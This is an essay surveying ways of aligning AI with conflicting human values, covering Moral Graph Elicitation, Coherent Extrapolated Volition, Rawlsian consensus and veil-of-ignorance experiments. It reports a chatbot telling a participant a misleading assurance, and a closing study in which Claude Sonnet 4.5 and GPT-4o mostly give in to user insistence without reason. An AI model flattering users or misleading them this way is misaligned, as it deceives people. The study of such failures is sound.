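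People may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a discussion if AI was going to facilitate it, though they had not seen what such a system produces. Reading drafts and writing replies also takes time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to reduce that time by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. But each representative would first need a good account of the person's values, which is what anyone collecting values is trying to get.

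### Interviews about choices

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that voting on statements doesn't reveal values at all. If two people vote for the statement that an AI should be fun, their votes don't show whether they care about the same thing. The paper is a little unfair to Anthropic's experiment, because its list of the "values" the experiment found includes a statement that participants had rejected, that the AI should not give advice. But the paper's general point applies to many statements that passed.

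One approach starts from Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing and don't treat merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because only it reflects what she wants to honour or cherish.

To make values specific, Klingefjord and colleagues ask what a person pays attention to when choosing. They record the answer on a *values card*, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to. Two people who both say they value honesty may get different cards because they use the word for different values. For example, one may attend to the strength of the evidence and the limits of her own knowledge, while the other attends to whether his words feel true to himself,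 even when they are risky to say.

The definition excludes slogans such as "Defund the Police". Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement *ideological* if it is meant to justify one social or political arrangement over another. When someone offers such a statement, a chatbot running on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, tries to find a value behind it. It may ask about a similar choice the person has made, the good thing a rule is supposed to protect, or someone the person admires.

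Their diagnosis is closer to MacIntyre's than to Berlin's. They think people often argue with phrases that have lost their connection to whatever made them matter. MacIntyre would try to restore that context by returning the phrase to a tradition, whereas they use the chatbot to look for it in the speaker's own life.

### How the graph ranks values

To decide what a chatbot should do when two cards conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which values are *wiser* than others. One value is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This may be because the first shows what was really important about the second, or because it balances the second with something else that matters. The idea draws on Taylor's account of reasoning by transitions and Chang's work on how values fit together.

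The process has five steps:

1. The software merges cards that express the same value, and checks with each participant that the merged card still fits.
2. GPT-4 picks pairs of values in which one could plausibly be a wiser version of the other.
3. For each pair, it works out what both values are really about and writes a story, in the first person, about someone who moves from one to the other.
4. Each participant reads three of these stories and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person became wiser.
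5. If a majority say yes, the graph gains a link from the less wise value to the wiser one, labelled with the context.

In one example, the context is a lack of motivation. The narrator used to rely on discipline and felt exhausted. Then a conversation about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator realised that curiosity works better. Participants agreed that "Igniting Curiosity" was wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". They judged neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment wiser than the other, because neither value clarifies or balances the other, so the graph has no link between them.

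Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values with PageRank, the formula Google originally used to rank web pages. It gives a value a high score if other high-scoring values link to it. Suppose five values each link to A, and A is the only value that links to D. A has five incoming links and D has one, but with PageRank's usual settings and every link counting equally, D scores slightly higher. If a value with no incoming links scores 1, A scores 5.25 and D scores 5.46, because D's score includes most of A's.

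Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to refer the best person they know, then following the referrals. Following referrals can lead to a value that few people think of for themselves. But the method assumes that being wiser is transitive, so that if A improves on B and D improves on A, then D improves on B. The winner can also depend on a single link, and therefore on one story.

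A developer could then train a chatbot on the graph. At each point in a conversation, software would identify the context, find the highest-ranking value for it, and rate possible answers by how well they fit that value's card. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet done this when they published.

### The trial with 500 Americans

They tested the process on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The typical participant took 15 minutes.

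About 97% of participants reached a values card, and merging the cards left 85 values, connected by 100 links. The graph contained one small cycle, in which each value was judged less wise than the next and the last less wise than the first. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the cycle's links when they ranked the values. They also report having to leave a conflict unresolved about 4% of the time.

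About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, 75% gained respect for the other participants, and 70% learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two votes on Polis, each with 300 people, and found that the interviews did better on every question they compared.

Another figure of 89% is harder to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, they report that 89% of participants thought their own value's position was fair after seeing it alongside one value that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. In an appendix, they describe the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. These are very different findings, because someone can think the position fair and still prefer their own value.

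Participants were about as likely to accept a card from a different question (38.3%) as one from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that values generalise to new situations. It may also show that the cards are too general to capture what is special about abortion. The software had picked cards on themes close to each participant's own, which would also have made them easier to accept.

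They also report that the graph gives weight to expertise. In 60 conversations with people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. It appeared in only 22% of the 60 conversations, or about 13. Those conversations produced 20 different values, so experience of the question had not led these people to a common answer.

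Each link is also based on few judgements. If 500 people each read three stories, they made at most 1,500 judgements, or no more than 15 per link on average, and fewer if some proposed links failed.

### From a slogan to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues give "Abortion is murder" as an example of a slogan that their process can turn into a value. They publish a conversation with a woman who began similarly, writing that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl "would be committing murder".

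The chatbot asked her about a decision these values had guided. She first repeated the commandment against killing, so the chatbot asked again. She then recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. She was already a Christian, but would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith and no longer considered herself pro-choice. She remembered how frightened she had been and that she had not fully considered the outcome. She now tried to think of how others would feel and turned to the Bible for guidance.

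The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, the consequences of not following them, and situations where the beliefs guide decisions.

She said that this was exactly right if the user was a Christian, but that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot told her that the card was personal to her and would not guide conversations with everyone. She still refused, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot treated her value as submitted.

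The interview showed that her verdict was tied to an episode in her own life, a concern for other people and a habit of consulting scripture, which a vote would have missed. But the card leaves out her condition about Christians and her reasons for thinking that abortion is murder, which were the baby's pain and soul and the sacredness of life. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the graph is meant to guide a model that serves everybody.

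MacIntyre could have used this card as an illustration. A rule that everyone should follow their own religion comes from a liberal outlook that respects individual belief. Her premise was that God has forbidden everyone to kill. The card replaced her claim about what is true with a description of what helps a believer, and she objected twice.

Her value then joined a branch of the graph about religion. The winning value in that branch was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Yet she had described changing from thinking mainly of herself to accepting what she took to be God's law, and she regarded this as growing up. This was a real example of the kind of transition GPT-4 was inventing for its stories, and it led her away from the pro-choice view.

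### Whether the conflicts were illusory

Klingefjord and colleagues explain the coherence of their graph by saying that value conflicts are often illusory. Sometimes one side has offered a slogan instead of a value, or the two values apply in different contexts. When a conflict is real, they say, people can often find another value that balances both sides.

This is partly true. In the abortion trial, a person who began from religious authority might want ChatGPT to help the girl find people with more life experience, while someone who began from a pro-choice position might want it to encourage her to make her own choice. A chatbot could easily do both, which would not have been clear from the political labels.

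But part of the result follows from the definition. If a statement that justifies one political arrangement over another doesn't count as a value, then the method won't record a disagreement about what the law should be as a value conflict. The claim that a fetus has a right to life is a premise in an argument about abortion, even if it is also a political slogan. Leaving it off the card doesn't show that the person rejects that premise or that her opponent shares it.

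The question also made agreement easier, because Klingefjord and colleagues asked how a chatbot should respond to a frightened girl rather than whether abortion is permissible. A priest and a doctor who performs abortions might agree that the chatbot should listen, avoid bullying her and suggest that she talk to someone she trusts, but they would still vote for different laws. Chatbot designers may need agreement only on how the chatbot should respond, which makes the trial more useful to them than to a legislature.

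GPT-4's role in the process also creates a difficulty. It chose which pairs of values to compare, decided what they had in common, and wrote a story in which the change was an improvement. Participants then judged whether the fictional person had become wiser, which the story was written to make plausible. It would be easy to imagine a story that goes the other way, about a pianist who relied on her love of music and never learned a difficult piece until she began to practise scales every morning. Taylor's own method includes checking the reverse move. If a majority approved of both stories, the link would reflect the writing more than the values.

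This also weakens the evidence from the missing cycles. If GPT-4 always writes the story in the direction it tends to favor, the graph may be coherent because one model's tendencies are consistent. In addition, Klingefjord and colleagues expect irresolvable conflicts to appear as cycles, but an evenly divided group would not produce one. If half the participants think that A is wiser than B and half think the opposite, neither direction wins a majority, so the graph has no link between A and B. The figure of 4% therefore covers only the conflicts that the procedure identified and failed to resolve, and can't be used to measure how often people's values conflict.

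Klingefjord and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They grant that an ideology can rest on a person's values, and argue that the interview uncovers those values. Their evidence is that people who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say the process captured what they cared about. This is reassuring, but the woman who accepted "Religious Adherence" only for Christians might have said so too.

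They also acknowledge that GPT-4's stories may be biased and that a convincing story could sway people, so they suggest using real stories from participants' conversations instead. They accept that the best values for a chatbot may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation. They expect some disputes to be about power, with no balancing value to find, and would settle those by voting or train separate models for different people.

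### Thick models of value

All three authors later developed their approach with a much larger group, including Tessler and Bakker from the Habermas Machine. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions need *thick models of value*, which are structured ways of recording what people care about, why they care about it and how their values are connected. Such a model would restrict what can count as a value, as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, while leaving people free to decide which values to hold.

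Edelman and colleagues contrast their approach with two existing ones. One records *preferences*, meaning which options people choose or rank higher. A preference for scrolling through social media looks the same whether it comes from friendship or addiction. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another does the opposite, this looks like a difference in taste because the data leave out people's reasons, such as the belief that free speech helps people find the truth, or that dignity and safety come first. The other approach writes values down as ordinary text, as Anthropic's constitution does. Edelman and colleagues think that political slogans can easily take over vague text, and that its writers have to keep patching it when it fails in new situations.

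Thick models are meant to distinguish values from passing fads and outside pressure, represent goods that people can only have together (such as trust within a community), and guide decisions in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a user who asks for help with her health may want vitality and joy more than the longest possible life, and an assistant with a good model of her values would find this out.

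Recording how people connect their reasons would help to distinguish value conflict from fragmented premises. But the woman in the abortion trial gave many reasons, and the format excluded the most important ones. Any model that restricts what counts as a value could exclude someone else's. And a legislator with a record of the reasons for free speech and for dignity still wouldn't know which should prevail. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

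Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise the whole field for neglecting what values are. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values, and found that most did not define values at all and relied on preferences instead. This criticism doesn't apply to Moral Graph Elicitation, which defines values in detail. Smart and colleagues also worry that researchers increasingly use language models in place of people. Klingefjord and colleagues did consult people, but GPT-4 wrote the cards that participants approved and the stories they judged.

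Klingefjord and colleagues also sampled only Americans. They wrote that it remained to be seen how well the interviews would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Translating the questions may not be enough, because a values card records what an individual attends to when making her own choice, and the stories ask readers to judge a stranger's inner growth. Yasawa islanders, who avoid guessing at other people's thoughts, might reasonably answer "not sure" to every story.

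## What to do about conflict that remains

Two people can explain their reasons in an interview, understand each other fully and still want opposite laws. One could then ask what they would want after much more learning and reflection, or leave their values as they are and look for a way of deciding that both would accept as fair.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Extrapolation* means estimating what people would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the values of all of humanity to give a goal to a future AI far more capable than any human. He didn't trust any programmer, including himself, to write down the right moral principles for it.

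In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A respects his decision without helping him. Fred's *volition* is what he would choose if he knew better. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

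An AI following the proposal would model everyone and estimate what they would want after four changes:

1. They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
2. They think faster and better, so they find simpler ways to get what they want.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were.
4. They have grown up further together, influencing one another as people do in real life.

People's own wishes would also determine which of their desires the AI should include. It would then act only where the results agreed.

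### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three things that make an estimate of someone's volition less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may or may not want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out today. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

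Agreement counts for more when people's wishes are strong and have little spread or muddle. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our extrapolated selves, far in the future, would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop people from destroying it.

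Where people's volitions diverge, the AI should leave the options open and wait for humanity to decide. If extrapolated opinion on abortion were evenly divided, for example, the AI would not settle the dispute. If there is too much spread and muddle overall, it must not guess, but should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that the failure is visible and safe. Yudkowsky would then allow it to look further ahead or try one other order of evaluation, with a human "Last Judge" to check the result. If that also failed, the conclusion would be that "humankind doesn't want anything" in the relevant sense.

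He wrote that his ideas were changing faster than he could publish them and that he might scrap the proposal within a year.

### Why wishes might converge

Yudkowsky expected some convergence because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also thought that opposing hatreds cancel out, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. But two people who love everyone can still disagree about who should have a piece of land.

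He developed the idea in an August 2008 post, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. The philosopher Richard Chappell (not the Chappell who criticised MacIntyre) had objected to his theory of what moral words mean. Chappell argued that if Bob's "abortion is wrong" is about Bob's morality and Sally's denial is about hers, they aren't disagreeing. The reply was that Bob's morality is less like a list of his opinions than like a long calculation he hasn't finished, so he can be mistaken about the result. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or have decided what a person is while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may influence him even though he no longer thinks it should. Or he may believe that God's word determines what is right, which the post treats as a mistake that better knowledge would remove.

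On this view, Bob and Sally disagree if their calculations have enough in common that one of them can be wrong about a shared answer. The post recommends assuming this about other humans and reserving the thought that "we have nothing to argue about" for something like a machine that only wants paperclips. That may be a good way to approach an argument, but it doesn't show that the calculations share an answer. Nietzsche drew the opposite conclusion from philosophers' long failure to agree about the foundations of morality. The National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010) presents his argument as a better case for scepticism than the usual reports of exotic customs.

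### Whether reflection leads to one place

The conclusions people reach through reflection may depend on the order in which they learn the facts. For example, a woman who is undecided about assisted dying might work in a hospice, see patients die in pain and come to support it. If she later read that some patients elsewhere felt pressured to die, she might conclude that the law needs better safeguards. Had she read those reports first, she might have come to oppose assisted dying, and later concluded from her hospice work that patients need better pain relief. Either way, she would know the same facts and think she had grown wiser.

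Yudkowsky anticipated this. He wrote that different possible futures of Fred would probably design different AIs, and his procedure would record the difference as spread. Letting the AI try a second order of evaluation is harder to defend. Suppose the first order produces no agreement and the second leads everyone to accept a permissive law. A third might have led everyone to accept a ban. Limiting the AI to two orders makes it harder to choose an order for the result it gives, but it gives us no reason to think that the order that produces agreement is the right one.

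Extrapolating people's values further may also increase disagreement. In *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, one contributor argues that people's ideals differ more than their wishes about practical matters, so coherence gets harder to reach the more we extrapolate. The contributor would first find what people agree on now and extrapolate only that. But in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, this method would start from that agreement, and Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to expose errors of that kind.

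Knowledge can also give people new desires. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wonders how a mathematical game played on a huge grid will end. If years of education turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it would be odd to say that he had wanted to know about the grid all along.

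The most serious difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as reflecting well. A Thomist may think that people learn to judge by acquiring the virtues within a community, while a secular liberal may think that they should step back from their community. A believer would say that Bob most needs knowledge of God. The woman who told a chatbot about her college pregnancy scare regarded turning to scripture as part of growing up. MacIntyre's problem also arises here, because people who have no shared standard for weighing their premises may have none for improving themselves either. Worley (2019) argues more generally, in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, that an AI can't resolve conflicts between people's values without assuming some norms, and that nobody can justify every such assumption without arguing in a circle.

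Yudkowsky replied that extrapolation needs no outside standard of wisdom. It would start from each person's present idea of wisdom, work out what that person would think wisdom was if they knew more, and repeat this for the wiser self until the answer stopped changing. This avoids putting self-appointed wise people in charge. But the programmers would still have to decide what "knew more" means, including whether someone who comes to believe in God has learned something. And the Thomist and the liberal might each reach a stable answer and still disagree, though they could converge if one of them went through the kind of crisis MacIntyre described.

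He also replied that people needn't agree about much. He mainly wanted "emergency first aid" for humanity, and guessed that people's wishes would converge most where the need was most obvious. That is plausible, but agreement about obvious needs is easy to find without extrapolating people's wishes, and it won't settle a dispute about abortion.

Yudkowsky's own advice for human institutions is more cautious. He thought nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to, and that we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. A government that followed this advice could tell a voter that she is wrong about deterrence, but it couldn't count her as an opponent of the death penalty on the grounds that ten years of study would make her one.

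### Agreement on principles for different reasons

John Rawls thought that the burdens of judgment would keep reasonable people divided about religion and the good life, so he looked for agreement on something narrower. In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different outlooks endorse the same principles for their basic political institutions, each for their own moral reasons. In the sixteenth century, by contrast, many Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only because neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, they would go on tolerating each other even if one side became much stronger, because their own beliefs would support toleration.

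Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building that theory into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people. He thought designers should instead look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and suggested three ways to find them: an existing consensus, a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and democratic discussion and voting.

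Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for a consensus, because writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended them. But the rights with the widest support, those against violence, give an AI little guidance in situations that don't involve violence. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed over what these words meant and how to apply them. More of them came from companies than from any other source, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. Gabriel welcomes agreement reached for different reasons, as long as people mean the same thing by the words they agree on. He concludes that it may be premature to speak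 of a consensus.

### Choosing behind a veil

Rawls's other device, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is to imagine people choosing principles for their society behind a *veil of ignorance*. They don't know their class, race, sex, abilities or moral and religious beliefs, so they can't tailor the principles to their own advantage. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that they know only what they have in common as free and equal moral persons.

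Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would first choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then allow inequalities only if these brought the greatest benefit to the worst-off and were attached to positions open to all. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average. Suppose one arrangement gives four people incomes of 4, 5, 6 and 7, and another gives them 1, 7, 9 and 11. Rawls's reasoning favours the first because its poorest person has 4 rather than 1, while Harsanyi's favours the second because its average is 7 rather than 5.5. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's answer to pessimism and an aversion to risk and ambiguity. If that is right, the veil alone doesn't determine which principles people would choose, because they differ in how much risk they will accept.

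Gabriel suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. The strongest version of this last principle would require AI to do the most for the world's worst-off people. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* recommends a similar rule for every inequality that AI affects.

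### Trees and an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the veil in a computer game about harvesting trees. Gabriel was one of the authors. Each participant belonged to a group of four, in which some positions offered many more trees than others. An AI assistant would help the group, and the participant chose its principle. It could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Some participants knew their position when they chose and others did not. The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five studies:

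| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle of helping the disadvantaged. If half of those who knew their position had chosen it, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

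After the game, participants moved to a new position and chose a principle again, this time knowing their position. Weidinger and colleagues looked at those who would now gain by changing principles. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil did so again, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their position. Among people who had first chosen to maximise the harvest, 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who had known their position did so again, so the veil didn't make people stick to that choice. The gap between 66% and 30% may not show that the veil strengthened anyone's commitment, because a disadvantaged player who knew her position could have chosen to help the disadvantaged out of self-interest, and would naturally switch when her position improved.

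In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for even less. This counts against the idea that people behind the veil are simply playing safe. But the fairness result is partly circular, because people who chose to help the disadvantaged would probably mention fairness when explaining why.

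The fifth study suggests that wording matters. When participants saw charts of what each principle would do but no verbal descriptions, the veil had no significant effect on their choices. The study was small, but the first study was about the same size and found a large effect. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers acknowledge that they used a single harvesting scenario and say that others should repeat the experiment in more cultures.

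### Whether the parties share an idea of fairness

The experimental veil hid only the participants' positions in the game and left them all their values, while Rawls's veil also hides people's moral beliefs. The experiments therefore show that the veil can reduce disagreement caused by self-interest, but not how it affects value conflict or fragmented premises.

The full veil is hard to apply to abortion. If the people behind it know that they have been born, they will probably protect a woman's freedom to choose. If they might turn out to be embryos, they may prefer a ban. Deciding which version is fair depends on whether society owes justice to an embryo, which is what the two sides disagree about. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, an introduction to theories of justice, accepts that the veil leaves out too much of the real world but defends it as a check on our own biases. People can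 still use it that way when thinking about abortion. For example, a man could ask what law he would want if he might become pregnant.

People who value fairness may also disagree about what it requires. Worley imagines a world with only Alice and Bob, who both want an AI to treat them fairly. The AI could let them both eat cake and pie or forbid them both from eating either, and either policy would treat them equally.

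In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*, MacIntyre objects that liberal states claim to be neutral between ideas of the good life but treat each idea as a preference to be weighed against others. A Thomist who says that a law is contrary to the human good wants others to ask whether this is true, but the state only counts his opinion. This arrangement suits people who think that a good life consists of choosing among many goods. MacIntyre therefore thinks that liberalism is one more tradition with its own idea of the good, and has no special right to set the terms for the others.

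Rawls accepted that no political order is neutral in its effects and that some ways of life will decline under free institutions. He claimed only that his principles don't depend on any one religion or philosophy, though they do assume that citizens are free and equal, which is also where Gabriel starts. MacIntyre is right that this premise is evaluative, but people can still share it. Pope Pius IX condemned liberal ideas of religious freedom in 1864, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council endorsed a right to religious freedom based on human dignity. Catholics could then support that right for Catholic reasons without adopting a liberal idea of the good life, much as Rawls hoped.

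Someone who rejects the premise has no such reason to accept the terms. They may still obey, but only as a truce, because they fear punishment or civil war.

### One law, three ways of deciding

Suppose a parliament of 100 members is debating assisted dying, with 60 in favour and 40 against. The numbers show how much each side would gain or lose compared with having no law:

| Result | Each supporter | Each opponent |
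| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority rule: assisted dying is legal and every hospital must offer it | +12 | −14 |
| Bargaining: it is legal, religious hospitals may refuse, and hospices get more money | +8 | +2 |
| Separate answers: each region makes its own law | +6 | −4 |

*Majority rule* gives everyone an equal vote and settles a yes-or-no question, though Arrow's theorem limits what any voting rule can do with three or more options. Majority rule also ignores how much people care. Here the supporters would give up only 4 points by accepting the bargain, and the opponents would gain 16.

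*Bargaining* can find that deal, but whether the parties reach it depends on what happens if they fail. If a simple majority can pass the law, the supporters can get 12 on their own, so they have no reason to settle for 8. If the law needs a two-thirds majority, they can't pass it alone, and both sides gain from the deal. Rawls refused to base justice on bargaining because the terms reflect each side's power to threaten the other. The opponents must also be willing to trade. Some may think that assisted dying takes an innocent life and regard the hospice money as a bribe. The +2 in the table would then be meaningless for them, because they wouldn't weigh the sanctity of life against money.

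*Separate answers* work best where people mainly want to live by their own beliefs, as with religious worship. They work less well where one side thinks the other is harming a third party. Someone who believes assisted dying is murder will still object to it when it happens in the next region, and a supporter who is dying in a strict region may be too ill to travel.

Gabriel gives three reasons why matching AI to each society's own principles has limits. Some societies support oppressive practices, societies with decent principles can still come into conflict, and a global technology may be hard to divide, as the internet has been. Yudkowsky considered giving each individual a separate answer, but objected that somebody would first have to decide who counts as an individual. An AI that followed only a baby's own wishes might never let the baby grow into an ordinary adult. He preferred to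 start with a collective decision because humanity could later choose to let individuals separate, whereas individuals who started out separate would have no way to change the rules between them.

### Keeping disagreement in view

Chatbots may give separate answers to separate people without anyone having decided that they should. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot trained in this way can express many views across all its conversations while each user mostly hears their own. They think a chatbot discussing a contested value should do three things:

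- *Scoping*: it acknowledges that the view it expresses is one among several reasonable ones.
- *Signalling*: it points out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence.
- *Repair*: it changes its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value that nobody had mentioned, and not because the user insists.

The study tested two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both companies have since replaced with newer ones. A user made a claim about a contested matter, then insisted on it without a new argument. Three people outside the research team scored each reply to this pressure from 0 to 1, giving it 0 if it lacked any of the three behaviours.

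| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models did best when a claim was factual enough to check, and worst on personal and professional questions, where they usually gave in.

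The researchers wrote the users' messages and call the study illustrative. In a third of the conversations, the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a fault. The researchers describe the figures for giving in as lower bounds, but they told the coders to count doubtful cases as giving in, which should make those figures too high.

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. Suppose a chatbot changes its advice about abortion after a user quotes the Bible. A coder who accepts only scientific evidence might say that the chatbot gave in, while another might say that it learned something relevant about the user's values. They suggest reporting the range of reasonable judgements, publishing separate scores for different standards, or choosing coders whose standards match those of the people who will use the chatbot.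 Under the last option, coders could excuse a lot of flattery if most users think that insisting is a good argument.

A chatbot can describe a disagreement about assisted dying and leave it open, but a parliament can't, because doing nothing keeps the existing law in force. The parliament can, however, publish the minority's reasons alongside the new law, as courts publish dissenting judgments, so that anyone who later applies or amends the law can see what it left out.
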